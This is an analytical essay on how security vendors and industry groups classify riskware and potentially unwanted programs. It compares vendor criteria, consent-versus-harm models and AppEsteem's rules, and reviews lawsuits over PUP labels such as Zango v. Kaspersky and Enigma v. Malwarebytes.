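Truesec sometimes found Elevate, a small open-source tool that gives another program higher privileges, installed beside AppSuite. Someone had recompiled and signed the copy, but it worked like the original, and Truesec saw no sign that it had run. The file alone is not enough to tell whether an administrator installed it for an ordinary job or an intruder put it there for later use in taking over the machine.

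Vendors have several names for legitimate tools that are dangerous in the wrong hands. Kaspersky calls them riskware, and ESET calls them "potentially unsafe applications". ThreatDown has separate detection types for riskware and PUPs. Microsoft and F-Secure classify some of these tools quite differently:

| Program | Microsoft | F-Secure |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktool | Malware | PUA |
| Monitoring tool | Unwanted software | PUA |
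| Torrent software | PUA on enterprise machines only | No separate type |
| Cryptocurrency miner | PUA on enterprise machines only | No separate type |
| Backdoor | Malware | Harmful |

Microsoft and F-Secure define hacktools differently. Microsoft defines a hacktool as a tool that someone can use to gain unauthorized access to "your device", so the likely victim is the computer's owner. F-Secure defines it as a tool that bypasses safety or security mechanisms, without specifying whose. F-Secure also says that whether a PUA is undesirable depends on the user's context. It gives the example of a network monitoring program that an administrator finds useful but that may invade the privacy of the person at the workstation.

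By default, F-Secure warns about a PUA and then lets it run, though users can choose to block PUAs instead. This suits a penetration tester, someone a company pays to attack its systems and find weaknesses, who knows what the tool does and can dismiss the warning. But an intruder who has taken control of the computer can dismiss it too. Microsoft's stricter label protects better against the intruder but inconveniences the tester, who has to arrange an exception for a tool they use every day.

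I would be a mistake to treat this as a disagreement about consent.

A tester who chooses a password cracker has read its description and chosen it freely, can see when it's running and can delete it at any time. The tool can satisfy every rule on notice, bundling and removal and still be dangerous, because those rules protect the user from the publisher. Riskware rules deal with harm the user could do to an organization or to people outside it.

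### One miner, four situations

The classification of a program that mines cryptocurrency depends heavily on who installs it and who pays to run it. Mining earns small amounts of money by running the computer hard, which uses electricity and slows other work. The table applies Microsoft's criteria to four cases.

| Who installs the miner | Who bears the cost | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
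| A home user, to earn money | The same person | None for mining alone |
| A converter's installer, without permission | The converter's user | Unwanted software |
| An employee, on an office computer | The employer | PUA |
| An intruder, through a backdoor | The computer's owner | Malware, at least for the backdoor |

The mining code could be the same in all four cases. The converter's user needs protection from a publisher, and ordinary PUP rules provide it. The employee needs no protection, since they chose the miner and keep the proceeds, but their employer loses.

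Microsoft gave this reason in 2018, when it reported an increase in legitimate miners in enterprise environments. It said that some miners aren't malicious, but that companies may not authorize them because they consume computing resources. Its list at the time didn't mark miners or torrent software as "enterprise only", but Microsoft described PUA protection as a feature for enterprise security administrators. The current wording makes the limit explicit and leaves home users free to mine on their own computers, which is sensible if the only objection to miners is that someone else pays for the resources they use.

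In an office, whether a tool is acceptable depends on the organization's permission, as it depends on the user's consent at home. A company may let its security team use password crackers but forbid them to everyone else. A security vendor can't know these rules in advance, so it makes sense to identify the tool and let an administrator decide. Calling the tool malicious would be inaccurate when the security team uses it, and calling it clean would leave the administrator unaware that another employee has it.

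This works less well when the possible victim is outside the organization. Suppose someone runs a password cracker at home against a stranger's account. A security product on the home computer can warn that person, who already knows what the cracker does and can tell the product to ignore it. The file never reaches the stranger's security product. A riskware label therefore protects outsiders mainly when somebody other than the tool's user controls the security settings. This limit also matters for AI models whose refusals someone has removed.

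## How separate criteria become a verdict

Few programs pass or fail every criterion. A toolbar may get proper consent for changing the search page but leave an updater behind when the user removes it. The security vendor must then decide whether to warn the user, block the program, remove it or do nothing. Some vendors weigh good behavior against bad. Others treat a single serious failure as enough to act on, or combine a list of criteria with their own judgment.

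### The coalition's risk model

After defining spyware, the Anti-Spyware Coalition published a "risk model" that describes how vendors assess individual programs. The draft came out in October 2005, and CIPPIC's *Anti-Spyware Coalition Releases Final "Risk Model" Document* (2006) dates the final version to 12 January 2006. The coalition had received more than 100 comments by then, according to BetaNews' *Coalition Finalizes Spyware Definitions* (2006).

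The model lists risk factors, which are behaviors that raise concern about a program, and consent factors, which are forms of notice, choice or control that reduce that concern. IT World Canada reports that the coalition considered the risk factors' effects on privacy, security and the user's experience. The coalition needed both lists because the same technology can help or harm. BetaNews' *Coalition Posts Spyware Risk Guidelines* quotes the draft's example of remote control, which lets support staff diagnose a problem.

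Advertising shows how the risk ratings work. According to MediaPost's *Anti-Spyware Group Issues Final Guidelines*, the rating depends on whether the user can tell which program an advertisement comes from:

- low risk, if the advertisement is clearly attributed to its program;
- medium risk, if the attribution is indirect, such as a label on a pop-up;
- high risk, if there is no attribution at all.

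Someone who sees an unlabeled pop-up may blame the website they are visiting instead of the toolbar.

News On 6's *Anti-spyware coalition publish guidelines on risks* (2005) lists other ratings from the draft. Installing a program without permission, interfering with competing programs and intercepting e-mail were high risks. Changing the home page or search engine was a medium risk, and collecting information through cookies was a low one.

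The coalition also ranked consent factors by strength. MediaPost's *Anti-Spyware Group Pushes Guidelines* reports that opting in to a bundled program counted as strong consent, while a mention in the license alone counted as weak consent. The draft also treated easy removal as a sign of consent. A person who keeps a toolbar they could easily remove probably wants it, as long as they know it is there.

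Counting easy removal as consent seems to conflict with the coalition's definition, which treats consent and easy removal as separate criteria and doesn't let one make up for the lack of the other. The two documents are compatible if the definition identifies programs that deserve a closer look and the risk model helps a vendor decide how seriously to take them.

The coalition later expanded the consent factors in a best-practices document. *Policy Post 13.2* lists "real value to users" among them, along with security and a way for users to seek redress. Value is an odd fit with consent, since a program can be useful to someone who never agreed to install it. Including it means the verdict can depend on a vendor's opinion of the product as well as on how the publisher obtained permission.

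### No formula for the verdict

Ari Schwartz of the Center for Democracy and Technology told IT World Canada that the model clarified the "specific, objective behaviours" that make programs dangerous. But the coalition gave no formula for combining them. Each vendor could choose how much weight to give a behavior, so two vendors could agree on all of a toolbar's ratings and still reach different verdicts.

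The adware company 180solutions, which later became Zango, objected to this. Its spokesman, Sean Sundwall, told MediaPost that the model drew appropriate boundaries around the worst behavior but left vendors enough latitude to make the standards meaningless. David McGuire of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that the coalition did not want to "homogenize" anti-spyware products and valued their diversity.

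Sundwall was right that a publisher could not use the model to predict a verdict, although 180solutions had an obvious interest in limiting what vendors could remove. McGuire also had a point, because if every product used the same formula, a mistake in it would affect every user, and a publisher that found a loophole would get past all the products.

The missing formula would be a bigger problem in a law. David Fewer, a lawyer at the Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic, suggested that the model could serve as a framework for anti-spyware legislation. Customers who dislike a security product's judgment can switch to another product, but publishers would have to obey the law. Legislators would have to set the threshold, which the coalition had avoided doing.

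### EnigmaSoft's 0 to 10 scale

EnigmaSoft, which makes the security product SpyHunter, still uses criteria drawn partly from the coalition's model. Its criteria show how a vendor can turn the two lists into a score. EnigmaSoft is not a neutral authority on them, however, since a rival has flagged SpyHunter itself as a PUP and the dispute went to court.

An analyst first determines how the program gets installed, then installs it and investigates what it affects. The analyst measures the risk factors and the consent factors, and weighs one against the other. The result is a score from 0 to 10:

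| Score | Level | Examples of behavior | Effect of strong consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | No known risk factors | Expected at this level |
| 1–3 | Low | Clearly attributed advertisements | May move the program to "safe" |
| 4–6 | Medium | Indirectly attributed advertisements, or a home page changed without disclosure or consent | May not prevent detection and removal |
| 7–10 | High | Unattributed advertisements, or disabling antivirus software | Typically ignored |

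EnigmaSoft ranks consent factors from Level 1 to Level 3. Clear file names are Level 1, a prominent disclosure outside the license or a chance to opt out is Level 2, and requiring the user to opt in is Level 3. The levels are cumulative, so a publisher gets more credit for both disclosing a behavior and asking permission than for doing only one.

Consent also applies to each behavior separately. A user who agrees to let the toolbar change the home page hasn't agreed to let it send their browsing history to its publisher. Otherwise, a publisher could properly obtain consent for something harmless and use it to excuse something else.

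Some risks are too serious for consent to offset. EnigmaSoft's example is installation through a security exploit, which may justify detection whatever the user agreed to. This seems right, because a publisher with real permission would not need an exploit.

The rule is harder to defend for some other behaviors rated high, such as allowing remote control of a computer, which a support technician's customer may have agreed to. EnigmaSoft writes elsewhere in its criteria that technologies are neutral and that context makes them helpful or harmful. It also admits that it may occasionally classify a useful program as malware, and advises users to check what SpyHunter finds before removing it.

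Consent can still help determine whether some behaviors count as high risks in the first place. For example, EnigmaSoft treats transmitting personal data without disclosure or consent as a high risk, but says it can be acceptable with both.

EnigmaSoft publishes its scale but not how it calculates a program's rating. It reserves the right to weigh factors as it sees fit, to use only some of them and to add others. One published factor is the publisher's location, which has nothing to do with what the program does. EnigmaSoft may rate software as high risk if its publisher is based only in China, the Commonwealth of Independent States or the Non-Aligned Movement and has no legal entity in the United States, the European Union or the Commonwealth of Nations.

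The company reasons that such publishers are generally beyond the reach of Western law. That could matter if a program later turned malicious, but it is weak evidence that the program will do so. An honest Indonesian company could get a bad rating because of its address and be unable to change it by improving its installer.

### Consent against consequences

The Swedish researchers Martin Boldt and Bengt Carlsson sorted programs by the user's level of informed consent and by how badly the program affects the user, without using scores. Their 2006 paper forms a chapter of Boldt's *Privacy-Invasive Software* (2007). An earlier classification had only two levels of each criterion. Boldt and Carlsson added a middle level of consent for people who agree to something without understanding it.

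| Informed consent | Negligible harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Legitimate software | Adverse software | Double agent |
| Medium | Semi-transparent software | Unsolicited software | Semi-parasite |
| Low | Covert software | Trojan | Parasite |

Programs in the top row count as legitimate, those in the middle row as spyware and those in the bottom row as malware. The columns describe how bad a program is, but only consent determines its group.

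As a result, a "double agent" counts as legitimate even though it causes severe harm, because the user knows about all of that harm. Boldt gives the example of someone who installs a file-sharing tool despite knowing about the questionable software that comes with it. Covert software is malware even if it does no direct harm, partly because its hidden presence could introduce weaknesses that the user has no chance to fix.

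EnigmaSoft would treat the two cases quite differently. If the software bundled with the file-sharing tool disables the user's antivirus, EnigmaSoft would rate it high and typically ignore the user's consent. An informed choice counts for more under the grid, while EnigmaSoft's rule protects people whose choice was less informed than it looked.

The grid is hard for a vendor to apply because the same toolbar belongs in one row for a user who reads and understands the notice and in another for a user who clicks through it. Boldt and Carlsson accept this, and argue that centrally made lists of spyware are bound to misclassify programs for many users. They also acknowledge that most of the software in their top row would move to the spyware row if people can't make informed decisions, and they thought that people couldn't at the time.

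Boldt and Carlsson proposed eliminating the middle row. If publishers had to describe their programs completely and clearly before installation, programs that complied would count as legitimate software, and security products could treat the rest as malware. But this works only if people read and understand the descriptions, and those who installed the weather program in the 2007 experiment seem to have barely looked at its short notice. Many of those users would still belong in the middle row even if the publisher had done everything they asked.

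The grid also measures harm only to the user, so a password cracker that someone uses against strangers could count as ordinary legitimate software.

### When one failure is enough

AppEsteem can list a program for a single Deceptor-level violation, without weighing the program's faults against its virtues. An excellent consent screen, for example, doesn't make up for a deceptive uninstaller.

This is easier to predict than a score. AppEsteem publishes its rules as instructions for AI coding tools, so that a publisher can have its installer checked before release. The tool marks each applicable rule as passed, violated or in need of human verification. AppEsteem warns that security vendors may still flag a program that passes, because a code review can't show some things, such as which advertisements a network will deliver.

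The checklist still leaves room for judgment. ACR-014, the rule against intentionally confusing people, also forbids being "unfair". AppEsteem tells its testers to apply it when a program tries to trick people and no more specific rule covers the trick. Where a rule's wording is ambiguous, readers should follow its intent.

### Listed criteria and open judgment

Malwarebytes' *PUP Reconsideration Information* gives judgment a much larger role. Its criteria include pop-ups, opt-out bundling, unnecessary changes to browser settings, toolbars that add nothing of value and difficulty uninstalling. They also include hurting the user's experience "in general". The company may list a program with questionable behavior even if it doesn't neatly fit any of the criteria.

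Malwarebytes also counts predominantly negative user feedback against a program. This is the most direct evidence of whether people want the program, which the name "potentially unwanted program" suggests is the test. But reviewers may not be typical users, and a competitor could organize bad reviews. Users also won't complain about serious problems they haven't noticed, such as a hidden transfer of data.

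Boldt and Carlsson proposed a system that would ask people to grade a program when they uninstalled it and show the results to anyone about to install it. Boldt cautions that such a system must withstand manipulation by individual users or groups. A vendor that relies on reviews faces the same risk, and manipulated reviews can do more harm if the vendor uses them to block a program.

Loeb (2016) reported that Malwarebytes was extending its definition of PUPs to exclude more software. The company, which was also the rival that flagged SpyHunter, said it had received "a mountain of letters with legal letterheads" telling it to stop, and took them as proof that it was hurting the PUP business. The letters suggest that the detections were costing publishers money, but they don't show that the detections were correct, since an honest publisher would complain too.

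### A weather toolbar under all three methods

Suppose a free weather toolbar does the following:

- Its installer plainly states that the toolbar will change the browser's home page to the publisher's own weather page, but the box accepting the change is already ticked.
- It shows pop-up advertisements labeled with the toolbar's name. Only the license mentions them.
- Its uninstaller reports that removal is complete but leaves an updater that still starts with the computer.

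A vendor that weighs each behavior separately could score the toolbar as follows. The published ratings are EnigmaSoft's. The numbers and the adjustments for consent are assumptions for this example. The numbers 2, 5 and 8 stand for the middle of the low, medium and high ranges.

| Behavior | Published rating | Evidence of consent | Adjusted rating | Assumed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed home page | Medium without disclosure or consent | Visible notice and opt-out, both Level 2 | Low | 2 |
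| Labeled pop-ups | Medium | License only | Medium | 5 |
| Updater left running | High | None | High | 8 |

The verdict depends on how these three scores are combined. Their average is 5, which makes the toolbar a medium risk, but if only the worst behavior counts, the score is 8 and the toolbar is a high risk. EnigmaSoft doesn't say whether it uses either method.

Averaging would let a publisher lower a program's score by adding mild behaviors. A password stealer with a score of 10 would fall to about 2.7 if it also did ten things that each scored 2. It seems better to start from the worst behavior and let other behaviors raise the score but never lower it. The toolbar would then get at least an 8. That may seem harsh for a leftover weather updater, since EnigmaSoft puts ransomware in the same range. An analyst could reasonably give the updater a 7.

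Under AppEsteem's rules, the changed home page is the least serious problem. ACR-151 requires informed consent to browser changes if the browser itself doesn't ask for consent. A pre-ticked box probably fails this requirement, but the publisher would lose only its certification. If the toolbar had also changed the search provider, ACR-104 would have applied. This Deceptor-level rule allows such a change only if the publisher openly offered it as part of the program's purpose.

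The advertisements are more serious, even though they are labeled, because disclosing them only in the license breaks ACR-006. The uninstaller also breaks ACR-117, which forbids suggesting that removal is complete when it isn't. Both rules are Deceptor-level, so either failure could put the toolbar on the blocklist.

Malwarebytes could flag the toolbar for its pop-ups, whether or not they are labeled. It could also object to the leftover updater, or decide that the toolbar adds nothing to the weather display that comes with Windows. Malwarebytes would probably flag the toolbar, but this isn't certain because it doesn't publish how many criteria a program must meet.

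A vendor could therefore justify flagging the toolbar under all three methods, but the methods differ in how the verdict changes if the publisher improves it. The weighing column in the next table uses the same assumed scores and bases the verdict on the worst behavior.

| Change | Weighing | Checklist | Open judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The uninstaller removes the updater | Falls from 8 to 5 | Still fails because of the undisclosed advertisements | One fewer objection |
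| The installer also discloses the advertisements and leaves the home page box empty | May fall to low | None of the failures above remains | Still at risk because of the pop-ups or bad reviews |

Under weighing, the publisher gets some credit for each improvement, so it has a reason to fix one problem even if it isn't ready to fix them all. With a checklist, the publisher can tell when it has done enough. Open judgment offers neither benefit, but it lets a vendor act if the improved toolbar annoys nearly everyone who installs it.

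### Predictable rules and discretion

A precise rule makes it clear what publishers must change, but it can also let them comply with only a minor change. AppEsteem treats words such as "problems" and "errors" in scan results as automatic violations, regardless of context. A cleaning program could comply by reporting 400 "issues" instead, and its users might be just as alarmed. Read literally, the rule would also be violated by a disk utility that accurately reports a read error.

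Discretion handles both cases better because an analyst can see that the cleaner is still designed to frighten people and that the disk utility's messages are true. Malwarebytes defends its right to change its criteria without notice by arguing that the publishers it faces are sophisticated businesses that quickly develop new forms of unwanted software. A vendor that could act only under existing rules would always respond to these new forms late.

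But a publisher acting in good faith can't comply with a judgment that nobody has made yet. It may spend months building a toolbar that meets every published criterion and then lose its users because an analyst considers it worthless. Discretion also makes bias harder to detect. When a vendor flags a competitor's product, outsiders can check whether it broke a specific rule, but they have much less to check if the vendor says only that the product diminished the user's experience.

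The acceptable amount of discretion should depend on the consequences of the label. Malwarebytes says that users can choose which of the programs it highlights to keep, so they don't have to lose a program they like if it is misjudged. AppEsteem's list can lead to blocking without any prompt, which is a good reason for it to rely mostly on specific rules. ACR-014 is troubling by this standard because it has the vaguest wording but can lead to the harshest consequence.

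A vendor can use its discretion more fairly by naming the behavior it objects to each time it flags a program. The publisher then knows what to fix, and others can see whether the vendor treats similar programs alike. If the same objection keeps coming up, the vendor can turn it into a rule and announce it before enforcing it. AppEsteem did this in its August 2026 list with ACR-015, a Deceptor-level rule due to take effect that October. The rule requires publishers to protect their programs from takeover and misuse, and to honor the claims they make about protecting users' data.

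## Who decides, and how publishers contest a label

Private security vendors, not regulators, decide whether a toolbar is a PUP, and they don't need anyone's permission to flag it. The publisher may first learn of the label when users complain that their antivirus product has blocked the download.

A publisher can lose customers and business partners because of a label. According to MediaPost's *'Spyware' Label Delays Deal, Sparks Libel Lawsuit*, a large web company approached the adware company 180solutions with an offer, but wouldn't go ahead until one vendor, Zone Labs, stopped classifying 180solutions' software as spyware. After 180solutions became Zango, it blamed security products for a decline in its customers between March and June 2007. Both claims come from a company that was suing vendors, so it had a reason to exaggerate. But many people probably avoid a program their antivirus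 product warns them about, and a publisher with only one product might not survive that.

### Appealing to the vendor

The Anti-Spyware Coalition published a process for publishers who disagreed with a label:

1. The publisher submits the program to the vendor and explains its objection.
2. The vendor recreates the user's experience by installing the program as a user would.
3. The vendor sends the publisher its result in writing.
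4. If the label stands, the publisher can change the program and submit it again.

Recreating the user's experience matters because a vendor that tests only the copy the publisher sends could clear a toolbar that most people install after seeing a fake Flash warning.

Publishers can use the written result to see what they need to fix, but dishonest ones can also use it to work out what to hide. The operators of AppSuite, the PDF editor with a backdoor, also appealed against their label.

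The main weakness of the process is that the vendor hears the appeal against its own decision. A publisher can show that the vendor got a fact wrong, for example that the uninstaller does remove the toolbar's updater. It is much harder to show that the vendor gave a fact too much weight, because the coalition never set any weights. 180solutions had complained about the latitude this gave vendors, and the coalition had defended it. The coalition couldn't make vendors follow the criteria, and the company's spokesman told MediaPost that the criteria's worth would depend largely on how closely vendors did.

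### 180solutions against Zone Labs

180solutions sued Zone Labs in November 2005, after talks between them had failed. MediaPost's *180solutions Sues Spyware Removal Company* (2005) lists claims including trade libel (damaging a product's reputation with false statements) and interference with 180solutions' business. The company wanted damages and an order forbidding Zone Labs to describe it as spyware.

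180solutions sued Zone Labs over a warning in its ZoneAlarm firewall that 180solutions' software was trying to monitor the user's mouse movements and keystrokes. The software used a Windows "hook" function, which can be used for such monitoring. BetaNews' *Adware Company Sues Zone Labs* quotes the complaint, in which 180solutions said that the warning was wrong about why the software used the hook, and that Zone Labs knew this because 180solutions had told it.

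If 180solutions was right, the warning presented something the program could do as something it was doing. Zone Labs seems to have softened the wording. MediaPost's *180solutions Withdraws Lawsuit Over 'Spyware' Label* reports that by November Zone Labs had changed its description of the Zango program from "dangerous" to "suspicious" and added the word "may" to its warning.

180solutions later withdrew the suit without telling the court why. According to SC World's *180Solutions backs out of Zone Labs lawsuit*, the companies did not settle, and Zone Labs did not change ZoneAlarm because of the suit. In BetaNews' *180solutions Drops Zone Labs Lawsuit*, a lawyer for Zone Labs' parent company said that a program's behavior triggers the alerts, not its name. The softer description had appeared by the month 180solutions sued, so the earlier talks may have influenced it, but no court ruled on whether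 the original warning was false.

### Section 230 and *Zango v. Kaspersky*

Suits like this became much harder to win in 2009, when a federal appeals court applied an immunity that Congress had created mainly with pornography in mind. Section 230(c)(2) of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects companies that filter online material. A New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible for libelous posts by its users, on the grounds that a service that chose to filter its message boards had to answer for what it missed. Legislators feared that rulings like this would discourage companies from making filters for parents. The immunity has two parts:

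- Subparagraph (A) protects a provider that acts in good faith to restrict access to material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable".
- Subparagraph (B) protects a provider that gives other people the technical means to restrict access to such material. Its text has no good-faith requirement.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), Zango accused the security vendor Kaspersky of overriding its users' choices. People who had Zango's software got constant warnings, and Zango alleged that the checkbox for stopping them didn't work. Someone who clicked "Allow" while downloading the software could get a second warning and be unable to install it. Zango contrasted this with McAfee, Norton and Webroot, whose products told users about Zango's software but let them keep it.

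The judges rejected Zango's argument that Congress meant to protect websites and internet providers, not companies that sell filters. Kaspersky's product met the statute's definition of a protected service because it filtered content and connected many users to the company's update servers. The judges also held that subparagraph (B) applied whether or not users could override a block. They wrote that anyone unhappy with Kaspersky could uninstall it and buy a less restrictive product.

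The ruling left open whether Zango's software was "objectionable" and whether subparagraph (B) should also require good faith, because Zango hadn't properly raised either argument on appeal. Even Kaspersky's supporters in the case, including McAfee and the Anti-Spyware Coalition, had argued for a good-faith limit.

Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried about where it could lead. He suggested that a browser company might secretly remove its competitors' websites from search results and claim the same immunity. Users who didn't know about the blocking would have no reason to switch products. His concern applies to unwanted software too. If an antivirus product silently deletes the toolbar's installer, the user may just think the download failed, and won't have the chance to disagree that a warning would have given them.

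Goldman (2009), in *Anti-Spyware Company Protected by 47 USC 230(c)(2)*, concluded that publishers could no longer use the courts to change a label. He took some comfort that most reputable vendors had their own way of correcting errors, but the ruling also let vendors ignore a publisher's appeal with little legal risk. Zango gained nothing from the questions the court left open. Techdirt's *Court Says Anti-Malware Software Maker Immune From Lawsuit From Zango* reported that the company seemed to be out of business by the time of the decision.

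### When a vendor labels a rival

Ten years later, the court heard a case that raised Fisher's worry about competitors. EnigmaSoft and Malwarebytes had competed since 2008 without flagging each other's products. In October 2016, Malwarebytes widened its PUP criteria, partly to cover programs that users didn't seem to like, and began flagging EnigmaSoft's SpyHunter and RegHunter. Malwarebytes' software quarantined both programs and, according to EnigmaSoft, stopped users from downloading them.

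Enigma called the new criteria a cover for unfair competition. It also alleged that Malwarebytes was retaliating against it for suing Bleeping Computer, a review website, and subpoenaing Malwarebytes in that case. Enigma said Bleeping Computer earned commissions on Malwarebytes sales. Malwarebytes replied that Enigma's programs used deceptive tactics to scare people into buying them.

The trial court dismissed *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* under *Zango*, but the Ninth Circuit revived the case in 2019 by two votes to one. The majority held that a vendor has no immunity if it blocks a program because the program benefits a competitor. One of Congress's stated aims was to preserve a competitive market for internet services, and they thought it would make no sense to let vendors use the immunity to drive each other out of business.

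The majority rejected Enigma's broader argument that "otherwise objectionable" covers only sexual, violent or similar material, so spam, malware and adware could still qualify. The decision therefore left most of the immunity in place for vendors that flag ordinary adware. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented because she found nothing in the statute about competitors, and she thought Congress should fix the immunity if it was too broad.

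The majority was right that unlimited immunity would be dangerous, but its limit depends on the vendor's motive, which is easy to allege and hard to disprove. Malwarebytes had never flagged Enigma before the quarrel over Bleeping Computer, which looks suspicious, but it had also just tightened its criteria for everyone. Another publisher, PC Drivers Headquarters, also sued Malwarebytes over a PUP label, and two district courts dismissed its suits before the 2019 ruling.

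It is also unclear who counts as a competitor. Microsoft makes a browser and a search engine as well as an antivirus program, so a toolbar that changes the search page could be a rival product. If that made the toolbar's publisher a competitor, many of the publishers Microsoft flags could at least try to get around the immunity.

### Which labels state a fact?

Losing the immunity didn't mean Malwarebytes had done anything unlawful. MediaPost's *Court Revives Cybersecurity Company's Claims Against Competitor* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2020. The case then went back to the trial court, which dismissed it again, this time because it considered the labels opinions. Malwarebytes welcomed the decision and quoted the judge's point that Malwarebytes users knew the criteria and could take a program out of quarantine.

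The difference between fact and opinion mattered because Enigma was suing for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law. To win such a claim, a company has to show that a competitor made a false statement of fact that was likely to influence buyers, not just that the competitor has a low opinion of its product.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2023), the appeals court again reversed most of the dismissal by two votes to one. It treated the three labels as follows:

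| Label | How the majority treated it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious" | Can be a statement of fact | From a security company, it plausibly means malware |
| "Threat" | Can be a statement of fact | The same |
| "Potentially unwanted program" | Not a statement of fact | Too vague |

Malwarebytes called its recommended check a "Threat Scan", and Enigma alleged that the default settings treated PUPs the same way as malware. Some of Enigma's customers wrote to ask why a security product was detecting Enigma's programs as malware.

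Judge Patrick Bumatay would have treated all three labels as opinions. He thought the words describe a range of features with no clear line between them, and that the ruling would discourage security companies from flagging dangerous programs.

The history of these labels gives the dissenting judge some support. The majority considered malware a yes-or-no question, but vendors often disagree about what counts. Kaspersky classified Zango's adware as malware, and Enigma listed adware as malware in its own complaint, while other vendors keep the two separate. Still, calling a program malicious usually implies something an analyst can check, such as a backdoor or password theft. It seems reasonable to expect a vendor using the word to be able to identify the malicious behavior.

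The ruling also gives vendors a reason to use vague labels. They had adopted milder words than "spyware" partly to avoid lawsuits, and under the 2023 decision "potentially unwanted program" can't support a false-advertising claim by itself. But a vague label is less useful to users, who learn from it only that someone might not want the program.

The mild label doesn't protect a vendor from every legal claim. The court also revived Enigma's claim that Malwarebytes interfered with its business relations by applying the PUP label and automatically blocking and quarantining Enigma's programs. It rejected a separate claim of interference with contracts because customers who cancel a subscription haven't broken a contract.

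### The case since 2023

On 6 June 2024, Judge Edward Davila of the Northern District of California refused to dismiss *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* a third time and gave Malwarebytes two weeks to answer the complaint.

The main question was whether a scan result can be advertising, and Judge Davila thought it could, at least on the facts Enigma alleged. The labels appeared during a free trial, next to an "Upgrade Now" button, and Enigma alleged that most Malwarebytes users were on the free version. Malwarebytes argued that it had told users what its labels meant, but the judge didn't think this was enough to end the case. Enigma said it had received hundreds of complaints, and that customers had cancelled orders and asked for refunds.

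Goldman, in the legal commentary *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, objects that the same label would count as advertising before a user pays but not afterwards. Tushnet (2024), in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?*, considers it a harder case, because a free sample of a database offers more information to people who pay, whereas the button in Malwarebytes' product sold the removal of programs.

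The courts made all of these decisions before any trial and assumed that Enigma's allegations were true. So more than seven years after Enigma sued, no court had decided whether SpyHunter deserved its label, and there seems to be no later ruling.

Goldman expects most security vendors to stop flagging other security vendors' products, even when they should flag them. He isn't neutral, since he worked on a brief supporting Malwarebytes earlier in the case, but vendors do have an incentive to stop. Users would then lose warnings about a kind of program they are likely to trust too much.

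He also points out that companies with free scanners sell upgrades by finding threats, which gives them a conflict of interest even when the flagged program isn't a rival's. A cleaner that reports trivial errors and charges to fix them can end up on Microsoft's list of unwanted software. A security product that exaggerated the danger of a harmless toolbar to sell a removal service would be doing much the same thing.

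### AppEsteem's lists and fees

A vendor can avoid some of these problems by relying on outside research from a company such as AppEsteem, founded by former Microsoft security managers. AppEsteem looks for Windows, Mac and Android apps and browser extensions that break its Deceptor-level rules. It lists them on a public website, with evidence of the violations, and in a data feed that antivirus companies can use for free. A second free feed lists the apps it has certified. AppEsteem also offers to help antivirus companies answer takedown notices from publishers.

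Its income comes at least partly from publishers. AppEsteem listed these services and prices in August 2026:

| Customer | Service | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher on the Deceptor list | Instructions for repairing the app and getting off the list | Free |
| Publisher that wants a single review | A report on which rules the app breaks, but no certification | $700 |
| Publisher that wants certification | Review, consulting and continuous monitoring | From $1,000 per app per month, for at least six months |
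| Antivirus company | Lists, criteria and help with disputes | Free |

AppEsteem certification costs at least $6,000 for a single app, and more if affiliates distribute the app. A publisher that stops paying for monitoring loses the certification, even if its app hasn't changed.

AppEsteem also runs a "Polluter" program for apps that it thinks spoil the user's experience. Publishers can repair those free of charge too.

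AppEsteem's instructions for AI coding tools, which are also free, could help people who ask an AI tool to write an installer and don't know the rules about pre-ticked boxes or leftover updaters. But AppEsteem also recommends them for questions about how to build installers that "avoid antivirus detection in the first place". Developers can do that honestly by following the rules, but a dishonest developer could ask the same tool for the least disclosure that would still pass.

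### Can a company sell compliance and judge it?

A company that publishes a blocklist and sells advice on staying off it has a conflict of interest. It could list apps to frighten their publishers into paying, or be lenient with publishers that already pay.

AppEsteem has a fairly good answer to the worry about extortion. A listed publisher can read the rules, fix the app and get off the list without buying anything. Outsiders can check the published evidence to see whether the app broke a rule. The antivirus companies, which AppEsteem says helped write the requirements, also make their own decisions. AppEsteem asks them to detect even a certified app if it breaks their own criteria, and to explain why so that the publisher can fix it.

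Leniency toward paying customers is harder to rule out. A publisher whose app is wrongly listed will complain and can point to the evidence, but if AppEsteem overlooks a customer's violation, there is no entry for anyone to examine. Its paid support also includes advice on avoiding antivirus flags, early notice of proposed rule changes and a chance to comment on them. Publishers' comments can improve a rule, but the people who end up with the unwanted software aren't offered the same chance to comment.

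The monitoring that customers pay for might still make their apps better behaved than most. The best test would compare how AppEsteem treats the same violation in paying and non-paying publishers' apps, including how long each gets to fix it. Without such a comparison, AppEsteem's certification is useful evidence about an app, but antivirus companies should still check the app themselves.

AppEsteem also has some influence over the antivirus vendors that use its lists. It runs a free monthly test of whether antivirus products detect Deceptors and leave certified apps alone, and vendors whose products pass may display a "Deceptor Fighter" logo. A vendor that disagrees with a listing only has to explain why. But copying the list takes less work than investigating each app and writing an explanation, so the test may encourage vendors to agree with AppEsteem more often than they would on their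 own.

### One vendor's verdict as another's evidence

Microsoft counts other vendors' detections against a program. One of its PUA categories, "poor industry reputation", covers software that trusted security providers already detect. Microsoft can therefore label a toolbar without finding a problem itself.

Vendors are often right to rely on each other's findings. They see different computers, and one may catch a toolbar reinstalling itself after another's test would have ended. Waiting for every vendor to repeat the work would leave users unprotected.

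But the value of several detections depends on whether the vendors reached them independently. Suppose that three vendors each wrongly flag one clean program in 20. If their mistakes are independent, all three will flag only one clean program in 8,000. If two of them copy the first, all three will flag one in 20. The publisher has three labels against it in either case, and anyone who counts detections, as researchers do with VirusTotal, can't tell which happened.

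Copying also makes a mistake hard to correct. For example, AppEsteem might list the toolbar because of its uninstaller, an antivirus company might copy the listing, and Microsoft might then flag the toolbar for its poor reputation. If the publisher fixes the uninstaller and AppEsteem removes the listing, but the antivirus company is slow to update, Microsoft can still rely on that company's detection. Other vendors may by then have started to rely on Microsoft's.

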